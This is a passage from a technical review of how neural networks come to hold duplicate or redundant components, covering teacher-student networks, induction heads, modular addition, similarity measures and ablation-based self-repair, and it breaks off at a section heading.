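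The student units started from different random weights, so training produced these near-exact copies. Each unit moved towards a teacher unit, and some moved towards the same one. In the two-unit label-noise experiment, by contrast, noise drew the units towards each other.

When Goldt and colleagues instead fixed every outgoing weight at 1 and trained only the incoming weights, the student used one unit for each teacher unit, and the surplus units carried no information about the teacher's output. Two student units that matched the same teacher unit would have added twice its activation, and training could no longer halve their outgoing weights to correct for this. Smaller incoming weights would not have corrected it either, because they change the shape of a sigmoidal unit's response as well as its size.

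The silent units did some harm. For small steps, Goldt and colleagues derive the student's final error as

error ≈ (σ²η / 2π) × (L + M/√3)

where σ is the size of the noise, η the step size, M the number of teacher units and L the number of surplus student units. With two teacher units, going from two student units to five multiplies the error by 3.6, because each surplus unit picks up noise. With both layers trained, the error falls as the student grows. For one teacher unit with outgoing weight v and a student with K units, it is

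error ≈ η(σv)² / (2√3 π K)

so five copies have a fifth of the error of one.

Splitting a unit into copies makes the network respond less to each noisy example, much as a smaller step size would, and this probably explains the benefit. A noisy example moves a copy's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weight, and the effect of that move on the output is again proportional to the outgoing weight. The output's response is therefore proportional to the sum of the squared outgoing weights, which is v² for one unit with outgoing weight v and v²/K for K copies that share v equally. This explanation is simpler than that of Goldt and colleagues, who describe the student's output as an average of several estimates of each teacher unit. The errors in those estimates are not independent, because noise in the targets reaches all the copies through the same error signal.

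Copies did not always form so neatly. Large students sometimes got stuck for a long time with their units spread unevenly over the teacher's. ReLU and linear students did not specialise. Each of their units overlapped with some of the teacher's units, and when both layers were trained, the final error did not depend on the student's size. A sum of ReLU units is easy to rewrite as a sum of different ReLU units, so a student can imitate the teacher without matching any of its units. However, the ReLU and linear students also started from much smaller weights, so the difference may not be due to the activation function alone. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues later produced a specialised ReLU network by changing only its initialisation.

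### Several induction heads for one job

Attention heads can also share a task. Barez and colleagues describe the circuit that a small two-layer transformer uses to predict C after reading the sequence A B C A B. A previous-token head in the first layer writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C contains information about B. An induction head in the second layer uses this information to attend from the second B to C, and copies C to the output.

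Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained such a model with eight heads per layer and no dropout. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again, whose label the model had to give. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could not memorise them and had to look back to the earlier part of the sequence. For a long stretch of training it guessed between the two labels, and then its accuracy climbed quickly from 50 per cent to 99.99 per cent.

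All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Singh and colleagues measured this by subtracting a head's attention to the wrong label from its attention to the right one. Head 3 emerged first and ended up strongest. Removing it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. But when the researchers kept only Head 3, accuracy was still about 98 per cent, roughly the same as when they removed only Head 3.

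Removing heads one at a time would have made seven of the eight appear to do nothing. Singh and colleagues warn against relying on such tests alone and conclude that the heads' effects add. Accuracy is a crude test of whether effects add, because one head's contribution can be enough to saturate the softmax. Still, the heads cannot be backups for one another, because they are in the same layer. They most resemble near-duplicates of different strengths, although the study compared their attention and accuracy, not the vectors they write.

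The extra heads also made learning faster. Singh and colleagues retrained the model eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a single second-layer head active throughout training. Every head learned the task almost perfectly on its own, but the jump in accuracy came later than with all eight.

If the heads only competed, they should emerge in the full model in order of how fast each learns alone. Head 3 was first in both cases, but Head 1 emerged second in the full model and was only the sixth fastest alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3 may have helped Head 1.

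The previous-token heads may explain this. The model had three of them in the first layer, and the connections between the two layers were many-to-many, so one previous-token head could supply several induction heads. Once training has built the previous-token heads for Head 3, a later induction head has less to learn. This explanation fits another experiment, in which Singh and colleagues fixed some of the model's activations at ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping. In a model with only Head 3 in the second layer, using clamping to supply what the first layer would otherwise have to learn shortened the jump from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000.

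That experiment did not test whether Head 3 speeds up Head 1. If it does, a second copy can be easier to learn than the first. This cannot happen in the models of separate pathways, because their pathways share an error signal but no weights, so progress in one pathway can only reduce the gradient that reaches the others.

### Modular addition keeps several circles

Some small networks keep several components that look alike but have different functions. In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value p, so with p = 59 the sum of 40 and 30 is 11. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on this task. Each number from 0 to 58 had its own embedding, a list of 128 trainable values that the network used in place of the number.

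Earlier studies had found that such networks arrange the numbers in circles, like the hours on a clock. On a circle of frequency k, the number t sits at the angle 2πkt/p, so adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. At frequency 8, for example, each number is eight places further round than the one before. For p = 59 there are 29 different frequencies, because k and p − k give the same circle.

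Random starting embeddings already contain all 29 circles in a weak sense. When an embedding has at least p dimensions, some linear projection of it gives a perfect circle at any chosen frequency. Training therefore selects from a stock that already exists. In these networks between three and five circles survived, and the signals of the others shrank almost to zero. (A circle's signal is the size of its frequency component in the embeddings.)

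#### Which circles survive

Ding and colleagues found that frequencies with a stronger initial signal were more likely to survive training. They took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the training data. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85. When they raised one frequency's initial signal far above the others, it almost always survived, and when they lowered it far below them, it rarely did.

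A frequency with a strong starting signal did not always survive. In another test, Ding and colleagues gave two frequencies a substantial starting signal and set the rest almost to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker survived more often the closer its starting signal was to the stronger one's. But some networks lost the weaker one and revived a frequency that had started near zero.

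How fast a signal changed in the first few steps also mattered. A simple classifier that used the signal and its early change to separate survivors from the rest was 83.8 per cent accurate. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency will die is right 83 to 90 per cent of the time. Unless the researchers balanced the two groups, the classifier adds little, and the experiments that altered the starting signal are the stronger evidence.

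The average number of surviving circles rose as the embedding grew from 16 to 128 dimensions, and it also rose with p. It fell with stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived, but the network failed on sums it had not seen in training.

#### Why the circles are not duplicates

One circle is enough in principle. Suppose that a circle of frequency k scores each candidate answer c by

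cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.994, a lead of only 0.006. When the scores from circles of frequency 1 and 8 are averaged, a wrong answer next to the right one on the first circle is eight places away on the second. The best wrong answer then averages only 0.842, which increases the lead to 0.158, about 28 times as large.

After the softmax, the right answer's lead in score determines how much more likely it is than its nearest rival. To make it 100 times as likely, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 810 with one circle and by about 29 with two. The larger factor needs larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

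The ablations are consistent with this picture. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle, the network could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. They then restricted the starting embedding to the frequency that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, but other frequencies grew back during training and the network finished with four circles. When they kept the two strongest frequencies, the network solved the task with only those, reaching a loss of about 10⁻⁷. Two frequencies chosen at random were not enough, and the network finished with at least three circles.

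The circles use the same kind of computation at different frequencies, and each one distinguishes the right answer from some wrong answers that another does not. They are not near-duplicates, because their activations differ, and a single circle is not a parallel mechanism in these networks, because it cannot solve the task alone. Some circles may still be surplus, since a well-chosen pair can solve the task, so a network with five could probably lose one without much damage.

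### A sparse subnetwork replaces a dense one

The circles survive as a group because each depends on the others, but a subnetwork that can do the whole task alone may displace a different one that already fits the training data. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied this on sparse parity, a task where the input is a list of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn which three. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and was trained on 1,000 examples with a weight decay of 0.01.

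The network learned the training examples early but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rose suddenly to 100 per cent, a pattern called grokking. To see which units mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed units one at a time, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as no prediction changed. The predictions depended on a large part of the layer before the jump, but afterwards on six units in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

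Until shortly before the jump, the future winners had about the same average weight size as the other units in the layer. Then their weights grew rapidly while the other units' weights decayed. The few winners alone came to reproduce the whole network's predictions, and the remaining units alone got worse at it. The pattern was similar with a tenth of the weight decay and with four hidden positions instead of three.

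During the change, a dense and a sparse subnetwork coexisted. Both fitted the training examples, but only the sparse one computed the rule, so they disagreed on new inputs and were not copies. Their coexistence was temporary, perhaps because of the form of the loss. Merrill and colleagues used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − f(x)y), where f(x) is the network's output and y the right answer. Once f(x)y reaches 1 on every training example, this loss and its slope are both zero. Only weight decay then acts, and it favours whichever subnetwork fits the examples with the smaller weights.

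The number of surviving units is also evidence about whether any of them are copies. Eight units can compute the parity of three values if each responds to one of the eight possible combinations, and Merrill and colleagues construct a version that needs only six. They suspect that their networks used one of these designs, in which each unit has its own task and none is redundant. A four-unit design also exists, but training never found it, so the result wasn't the smallest possible network.

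Weight decay alone does not explain why no spares remained, because in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units it does not favour one copy over several. The pruning method could also miss some copies, because it stops only when a prediction changes, and removing a spare does not change any. However, training drove the weights of most units almost to zero, so there are unlikely to be many undetected copies.

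### Networks built to hold copies

Researchers can also force a network to contain more than one solution. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a two-layer transformer with randomly dropped layers, and it learned to copy a number in both of its attention blocks. They used this network to check a test for hidden redundancy.

The test compares two ablations. If a component has an equivalent elsewhere, removing it from the full model should do little damage, and removing it from a stripped-down circuit that lacks the equivalent should do much more. On the toy model, the test correctly flagged many of the attention components. The test works only when the equivalent makes up for nearly all of the loss. Otherwise both ablations do damage, and the amounts are hard to compare.

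Copies can also span a whole network. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, changed an image classifier to take three images at once and give an answer for each. During training the images were unrelated, so features of one were useless for classifying the others. At test time the researchers supplied the same image three times and averaged the answers. This design added only 0.03 per cent more weights to a network of about 36 million.

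Separate subnetworks formed inside the shared layers. Havasi and colleagues varied one image while holding the others fixed and recorded which units responded. Almost every unit responded to only one of the images. When given the same test image, the subnetworks disagreed about as often as separately trained networks do, so they are parallel mechanisms for the same task rather than near-duplicates.

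A control shows how much this depended on the unrelated inputs. Havasi and colleagues trained a network that took one image at a time and had several outputs, each of which had to classify it. The outputs' predictions were nearly identical on all the test images, because they relied on the same features. Training several outputs to give the same answer therefore isn't enough to make a network learn several ways of reaching it. The shared layers could still have contained duplicates, since the comparison covered only the outputs.

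A network's capacity also limits how many subnetworks it can hold. Havasi and colleagues chose the design because engineers can remove 70 to 80 per cent of the connections in many networks without much loss, which suggests room for three or four subnetworks. Each subnetwork's accuracy fell slowly as they added more. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the subnetworks used capacity better when their training images were no longer fully independent, because the subnetworks could then share features.

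These experiments show that a network can hold several solutions and that gradient descent can find them. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, where no layers are removed at random and every output depends on the same input.

### Dropout when units are scarce

Dropping units at random could encourage copies. The noise calculation for dropout predicts that a contribution will spread over several units, but it assumes that spare units are available. Many networks have more features to represent than units, and they represent features with overlapping combinations of units, which researchers call superposition. In these networks, a copy takes up capacity that another feature could use.

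Dropout can reduce the number of features represented by toy autoencoders, which compress their inputs into a few hidden units and then reconstruct them. With two hidden units and five features that are rarely present together, training without dropout represents all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the network represents at most four, as two opposite pairs, and each pair lines up with a single unit. A rate of 0.15 gives results in between. Reconstruction is worse at both dropout rates than without dropout, and longer training doesn't close the gap.

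One proposed explanation is that a feature spread over n units loses none of them to dropout with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the dropout rate. At p = 0.4 that is 60 per cent for one unit and 22 per cent for three. Losing one of three units destroys only part of the signal, but in a crowded layer every disturbance also affects the other features that share those units. The results were mixed when features were common and differed in importance, with dropout slightly increasing superposition. This evidence comes from informal runs on very small networks, so it mainly shows that dropout does not guarantee copies.

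### What the copies had in common

Copies formed on their own in the teacher-student networks and among the induction heads. In both cases, several components in the same layer could each perform the same function, and later weights could adjust how much each one contributed. The teacher-student experiment shows that these adjustable weights matter, because fixing the outgoing weights left the surplus units inactive.

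The later copies must also have had some error left to learn from. Head 3 alone got about 2 per cent of the answers wrong, and the student units all began to learn before any had matched the teacher exactly. In the designed networks, the researchers created this error by dropping layers or by giving each output its own image. In the sparse parity network, the few winning units fitted every example and left no error for the others to learn from.

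Large steps balanced the two-pathway tanh network, but they were not necessary for duplicates to form. Singh and colleagues got several induction heads using Adam with a step size of only 0.00001.

Weight decay seems the most likely explanation for the different outcomes of these experiments. Singh and colleagues don't list it among their training settings, and neither do Goldt and colleagues for the run that produced copies. The modular addition and sparse parity networks, where most components died, both used it. But the tasks and architectures also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of weight decay. Two studies did vary weight decay, but neither counted copies. Ding and colleagues counted surviving circles, and Merrill and colleagues, who tried a weaker setting, counted the units that the predictions depended on.

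The teacher-student network would allow a direct test. A sigmoidal unit has to keep its incoming weights at full size to match the teacher, so each extra copy adds to the weight-decay penalty. With 500 inputs and incoming weights of typical size 1, the squared weights of a unit with an outgoing weight of 4 sum to about 500 + 16 = 516. For two copies with outgoing weights of 2 each, the sum is about 1,000 + 8 = 1,008. Even mild weight decay should therefore favour merging the copies, at least after a long enough run. Goldt and colleagues tried weight decay, but only in networks with fixed outgoing weights, where the surplus units could not share a teacher unit.

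## How much duplication is found in trained networks

In the small-network experiments, researchers knew how many features the task required, so they could count the surplus units. Nobody knows that number for a network trained on photographs or text, so researchers have to infer duplication from the units' activations or from what happens when they switch some units off.

The older pruning results are little help here, because engineers can remove parts that never did anything as easily as copies.

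### Measures of similarity and their false positives

Suppose a and b are independent signals of equal variance, and compare two layers of four units each. In the copied layer, the activations are a, a, b and b. In the mixed layer, they are a, b, (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Only the copied layer contains duplicate units, but the two layers are equivalent under most similarity measures.

Pairwise correlation can distinguish copied units from units in the mixed layer, because it is 1 for two copies and never exceeds 0.71 between units in the mixed layer. But it still depends on the data, since two units that read neighbouring pixels correlate strongly on ordinary photographs. Cosine similarity between raw ReLU activations can also be high for unrelated units, because the activations are never negative. For example, two unrelated units that both have a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation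 of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

A second approach is to predict one unit's activation from a weighted sum of the others. The score, R², is the share of the unit's variance that the prediction explains. R² is 1 for every unit in both layers, because (a + b)/√2 is a weighted sum of the first two units even though it matches neither of them. Researchers often use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, and count how many directions explain, say, 95 per cent of the variance. This count can miss small but important signals. A unit with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 10 affects the next layer as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, but has a hundredth of the variance.

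Some measures give a single number for a whole layer. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, define redundancy as a departure from statistical independence. One of their versions takes the share of the variance along each principal direction and computes

redundancy = 1 − (effective rank)/D

where D is the number of units and the effective rank is e raised to the entropy of those shares. The copied layer has two directions with equal shares, so its effective rank is 2 and its redundancy is 0.5. The mixed layer has exactly the same score.

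Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Kornblith and colleagues used to compare layers, can also give high scores without any duplicates. Take 100 units, each of which adds a private signal to one signal that all of them share, with equal variances. Any two units have a correlation of only 0.5. The CKA between 10 of these units and all 100 is

√(10 × 103 / (13 × 100)) = 0.89

although the 10 units carry nothing of the other 90 private signals. The shared signal dominates the comparison.

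The last approach keeps a random subset of a layer's units and checks whether the network, or a new classifier, still works. Any two units in the mixed layer recover both signals, but two random units in the copied layer do so only two times in three, since both may be copies of the same signal. A layer without copies can therefore pass this test more easily than one with them.

What the test shows also depends on whether researchers retrain the weights after selecting a subset of units. A newly trained classifier can amplify a faint signal that the original network ignored, so its success shows only that the selected units contain the information. Without retraining, the units have to work with the existing outgoing weights, so success also shows that the network spreads its answer over many units.

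### Equivalent groups in wide image classifiers

The most detailed study without retraining is *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021). They wanted to know why image classifiers keep improving as they get wider, even after they have enough weights to fit every training image. They measured the test error of wide trained networks using only random subsets of neurons in the last hidden layer, drawing 500 subsets of each size.

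Small subsets improved quickly as they grew. Beyond a critical size, the improvement followed a slower law:

error(w) − error(∞) ∝ 1/√w

Here w is the number of units kept, and error(∞) is the error of an average over 20 of the widest networks. Keeping four times as many units halves the excess error. Whole networks of width w followed approximately the same law and had about the same error as a subset of w units from a wide network.

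One would expect this law if groups of units estimated the same features with independent errors, since averaging m such estimates divides the error by √m. Doimo and colleagues therefore conclude that extra units first learn new features and, beyond the critical width, repeat features the layer already has. They call any subset of units above the critical size a clone, though no unit in one clone has to match a unit in another.

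Two further tests support this reading. Doimo and colleagues predicted the full layer's activations from each subset with a linear map, and R² approached 1 at roughly the critical size. Below that size, the prediction errors of different units were correlated, which means that the subset lacked something the units shared. Above it, the correlation fell almost to zero, so the remaining differences looked like independent noise.

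| Task | Units in last hidden layer | Critical subset size | Groups of that size in the layer | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 | about 10 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 512 | about 100 | about 5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 | 14 |

The number of groups is the width divided by the critical size, so it grows in proportion to the width. The intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many coordinates it takes to describe the layer's activations, is far below the critical size in all three cases.

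#### When the groups form

Snapshots during training show that the groups are not present at the start. In a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the prediction errors fell gradually until epoch 160, when the full network first classified every training image correctly. Over about the next 20 epochs, subsets of 128 and 256 units also reached zero training error, while subsets of 64 units levelled off above zero. The test error fell slightly in the same period and then stopped improving.

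The groups formed only when the network fit its training set without error and was trained with regularisation, in this case weight decay. They did not require dropout. When Doimo and colleagues stopped training early, the subsets did not become independent of one another. When they trained the same network without weight decay, the subsets' error did not follow the 1/√w law, and their prediction errors stayed strongly correlated throughout. The same happened with a second architecture.

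They found no equivalent groups in networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their largest network had 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, four times the usual number, and still misclassified about 8 per cent of the training images. A random half of those units could not reconstruct the full layer. On the easier data, widening only the last hidden layer of a narrow network did not lower its test error, but widening only the earlier layers produced redundancy in the last one.

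The role of weight decay is surprising, because most of the surplus units died in the small networks trained with it. The two results are compatible if weight decay both removes units that contribute nothing and erases what is left of each surviving unit's random starting weights. With a step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, 60,000 steps of plain gradient descent shrink any part of a weight that the gradient does not renew to about 5 per cent of its starting size. Mostly the features that help with the task remain, and all the units draw on the same ones. Without weight decay, the random leftovers also remain, and they are correlated among units that read the same earlier layer. Doimo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

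The 1/√w law is weaker evidence than it looks. Any sum of many terms of similar size behaves this way when someone keeps a random part of it, whether or not the terms come in groups. The exponent also depends on how noise in the activations translates into wrong answers. If the excess error grew with the variance of the noise, it would fall as 1/w. Doimo and colleagues note that earlier work on networks without weight decay did find 1/w. The conditions under which the groups appear, and the uncorrelated prediction errors, are better evidence. (*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo's doctoral thesis, has a chapter on the same work, so it isn't an independent confirmation.)

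### Units that can go and units that repeat others

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a network might not need all its units. A set of units is prunable if removing it barely changes the network's outputs. A unit is redundant if its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer. Units in the mixed layer meet this definition, so redundant units need not be copies.

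Casper and colleagues prove with simple constructions that the two properties are independent. Start with a unit whose activation is u and whose outgoing weight is θ, then double the layer:

| Activations | Outgoing weights | More prunable? | More redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, u | θ, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| u, v (unrelated to u) | θ, 0 | Yes | No |
| u, u | (θ + b)/2, (θ − b)/2 | No, if b is large | Yes |

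In all three cases the output is still θu. In the last one, if θ = 1 and b = 20, the weights are 10.5 and −9.5, and removing the first unit changes the output from u to −9.5u. The two units have identical activations, but removing either one greatly changes the output, so a researcher who looked for duplicates by removing units would conclude that both were unique.

To measure prunability and redundancy in trained networks, Casper and colleagues built each architecture at five widths, from a quarter to four times the normal size. For prunability, they switched off random units until the predicted label had changed on 20 per cent of the test images. For redundancy, they counted the principal directions needed to explain 95 per cent of a layer's variance and treated the units beyond that number as redundant. They then calculated the gain, the average factor by which the number of prunable or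 redundant units rose when the width doubled. In randomly initialised networks, both numbers should grow in proportion to the width, giving a gain of 2.

| Networks | Gain in prunable units | Gain in redundant units |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers | 3.15 to 3.86 | 1.79 to 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers, true or random labels | 1.97 to 2.69 | 2.21 to 2.59 |
| CIFAR-10, with and without regularisers | 2.70 to 2.93 | 2.17 to 2.39 |
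| CIFAR-10, three initialisations | 2.29 to 2.81 | 2.25 to 2.42 |
| Small networks on random inputs | 2.03 to 2.14 | 2.08 to 2.45 |

Going from a quarter of the normal width to four times the normal width takes four doublings, which increase the total number of units 16-fold. Over that range, a gain of 3.15 per doubling would multiply the number of prunable units by about 98, and a gain of 2.2 would multiply the number of redundant units by about 23. On ImageNet, the extra width therefore went mainly into prunable units, while the share of redundant units stayed roughly constant. This agrees with the absence of equivalent groups in the ImageNet networks that Doimo and colleagues trained. The number of units that were neither prunable nor redundant also rose with width, but more slowly.

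Initialisation changed the balance between the two kinds. Casper and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks without regularisation, varying only their width and the variance of their starting weights. With low variance, wider networks tolerated losing more units, but correlations between pairs of units in the last convolutional layer rose only slightly. With high variance, tolerance improved much less with width, while the correlations rose substantially. Whether the starting weights came from a normal or uniform distribution mattered little. Test accuracy did not fall with width at either variance. High starting variance is thus the clearest case here in which extra width produced units that resemble one another in pairs, not just in combination.

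Redundant units also appeared in networks that could only memorise their training labels. When Casper and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled images, the number of redundant units still more than doubled each time the width doubled.

They found that data augmentation, dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on the gains. This seems to contradict Doimo and colleagues' result on regularisation, but the two studies measured different things. A count based on 95 per cent of the variance ignores small prediction errors, and the effect of weight decay on equivalent groups showed up in those errors. A gain is also a rate of growth, so two sets of networks can have the same gain and very different numbers of redundant units.

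### Random subsets of pretrained networks

Many engineers adapt a network trained on one large dataset to another task by training only a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, asked how many of the layer's units such a classifier needs. (Vedant Nanda, the first author, is not the Nanda who studied self-repair with Rushing.) They used 30 diverse pretrained image models and trained a new classifier on each random subset of units, so their test is more lenient than the one without retraining.

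In a standard 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a random 20 per cent of a layer's units gave an accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 5 per cent of the full layer's. Different random picks of the same size gave nearly the same accuracy. Nanda and colleagues report the fraction of units that one can discard while keeping 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy, and the table converts some of these fractions into the approximate number of units that must remain.

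| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |
| Vision transformer (ViT S-16) | 384 | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |

The number of units needed depends heavily on the new task. In the same layer of ResNet50, 90 per cent of the units appear surplus for distinguishing ten kinds of object, but only 20 per cent for distinguishing 102 kinds of flower. This also explains how a layer can appear highly redundant here when Doimo and colleagues, who tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the original outgoing weights, found no equivalent groups in such networks.

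Redundancy also depended on how the network was first trained. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, produced much more of it. In one adversarially trained network, a random tenth of the units had a CKA above 0.9 with the whole layer. When Nanda and colleagues narrowed the layer and retrained the network, the redundancy dropped significantly. Training with a penalty on correlations between units had surprisingly little effect on redundancy. Such a penalty should break up near-duplicate pairs, so this result suggests that those pairs were not the main reason random subsets worked.

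### Clusters with and without dropout

Dropout should in theory spread each contribution over several units, so networks trained with and without it can also be compared for duplication. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped the units of image classifiers into clusters, using either the weights that connect them or the correlations between their activations. They were looking for groups that specialise in a subtask, and near-duplicates could cause false positives because a cluster of copies would also look specialised.

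To check, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with both dropout and a weight penalty, and others with neither. They expected less redundancy without the regularisers, and found that clusters in the unregularised networks looked specialised on many of their measures. They conclude that their clusters reflect more than redundancy. However, this comparison is hard to rely on because the published results for the unregularised networks are identical in two tables that describe different tests. At least one table probably contains a copying error.

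For each cluster in the regularised networks, Hod and colleagues searched for an image that excites all its units at once. Clusters based on activations responded about twice as strongly as random groups of the same size, while clusters based on weights responded no more strongly than random groups. Near-duplicates would produce this pattern, since an image that excites one excites the others, but so would units that detect different parts of the same object.

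Removing clusters gave weaker evidence that they consist of copies. Removing a whole cluster of copies would delete every copy of a feature, so it should do more harm than removing a random group. In the regularised networks, it typically did less harm.

### One feature or several mechanisms

A layer could pass all the tests that Doimo and colleagues used, have a random subset of units that performs well, and have a high count of redundant units without any two units matching. We would also expect these results if the layer contained a modest number of features and each unit responded to a different mixture of them, like the mixed layer with a and b. The layer would then have one copy of each feature, spread over many units.

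Surplus units are likely when a network has few output classes. The last hidden layer of a ten-class network affects the output only through ten weighted sums, so most of 512 units are surplus for computing the output even if no two are alike. Nanda and colleagues connect their result to neural collapse, a tendency late in training for all images of a class to produce nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer. Ten such points differ along at most nine directions. A thousand points can differ along 999, which leaves far less room for surplus units in an ImageNet classifier.

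Random subsets of units can help distinguish a layer of copies from a layer of mixed features. Suppose a layer carries 100 independent features. If it consists of 100 equally large groups of identical units, a random choice of 100 units misses 37 of the groups on average, and covering all the groups takes about 519 units. If every unit is a different mixture of the 100 features, 100 random units are generally enough to recover them all. In both cases, the best 100 directions, which principal component analysis would find, recover everything. Random units should therefore match the best directions if the layer is mixed, and recover much less if it consists of copies.

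Nanda and colleagues found that a classifier trained on k random units did about as well as one trained on the top k principal directions, once k was large enough. This favours mixtures over groups of copies, but the need for a large k weakens the evidence. When k is well beyond the number of useful directions, both classifiers approach the accuracy of the full layer, and they would match whether the units were mixtures or copies.

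Real layers probably contain some of each. Chen and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical units in trained image classifiers, and Casper and colleagues found strong pairwise correlations in wide networks with high starting variance. Whether these near-duplicate units are also duplicate subnetworks depends on the layers below them. Two units in the last hidden layer can both take the same feature as input from the layer before, so the network computes that feature once and repeats only the last step. The uncorrelated prediction errors don't show whether this is happening, because slightly different random weights in the last step are enough to produce them. Showing that a feature has two separate mechanisms would require tracing both units back through the network and finding that they rely on different earlier units.

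### Neurons and layers in language models

All these measurements come from image classifiers, and the argument from few output classes does not apply to language models. GPT-2 Small, for example, scores 50,257 possible tokens using a final vector of 768 numbers for each input token. Its output can in principle use every direction in that vector, so a language model should have less unused capacity of this kind than a ten-class image network.

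A 2020 study by Dalvi and colleagues, described by Nanda and colleagues, provides some evidence of surplus neurons. Dalvi and colleagues pooled the neurons from all layers of two pretrained language models and found that a much smaller set was enough for good performance on other tasks. They chose that set for its usefulness, whereas the image studies drew theirs at random. Good performance from a chosen set shows that many neurons are unnecessary for a particular task, but it doesn't show that the discarded neurons carried the same information as those kept. Because the pool included every layer, a feature that persists in the residual stream could also be counted several times.

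The residual stream can make adjacent layers look dispensable as well as alike. Suppose the stream has a length of 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. Skipping the layer turns the stream by less than three degrees, and the layers above will often give nearly the same output. As with the early experts in OLMoE, a layer that can be skipped with little effect may duplicate another or may just contribute little.

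Removing layers in pairs helps separate these cases. If skipping either of two layers raises the loss by 0.05 and skipping both raises it by 0.10, each makes its own small contribution. If skipping both raises it by 2, each can compensate for the other's absence. They may still compute different things, since two different mechanisms that favour the same token would give the same result. The number of deletable layers is therefore a poor estimate of the number of duplicates. It includes layers that do very little and misses layers whose contributions partly cancel, such as the pair with weights of 10.5 and −9.5.

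## What happens when one component is removed

Similarity measurements can show that two components carry the same information, but not whether the network would still work without one of them. Ablation tests this on a trained network, but the result is easy to misread because later components may change their outputs in response.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component's output affects the correct token's logit directly and may also affect it indirectly by changing what later components compute. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let later components recompute their outputs.

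Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablation reduces it to zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If nothing downstream responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the network has made up 60 per cent of the drop.

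If the logit falls by 0.8 instead, the formula gives −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components that relied on the head's output perform worse without it. A negative result means the opposite for a head that lowers the right token's logit. Removing a head with a direct effect of −0.5 should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, the formula also gives −0.3, but here the rest of the network has compensated.

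Self-repair is a net figure. If some later components lose 0.3 because they depended on the removed head and others gain 0.3, self-repair is zero, the same as if nothing had responded. Researchers can separate the losses from the gains by freezing some later components at their normal activations while the others respond.

### Zero, average and resampled ablation

Zero, average and resampled ablation (which substitutes the component's output on another input) are all meant to remove what the component contributes on the current input, but they also change other things.

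Suppose an attention head always adds 10 in some direction, plus or minus 0.5 depending on the input. Average ablation replaces the head's output with its average, which removes only the variation that carries the information. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, so later layers receive an input unlike anything in training. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation could change in response. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

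The average may also be an output the head never produces. If a head writes +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, its average is 0. Resampled ablation uses an output the head does produce, but that output carries information about the wrong input, and the result depends on which input the researchers draw. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took replacements from 15 other prompts. Averaged over all 15, the ablated layer's direct effect was close to zero, but single replacements varied a good deal.

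### Backup heads in a sentence-completion task

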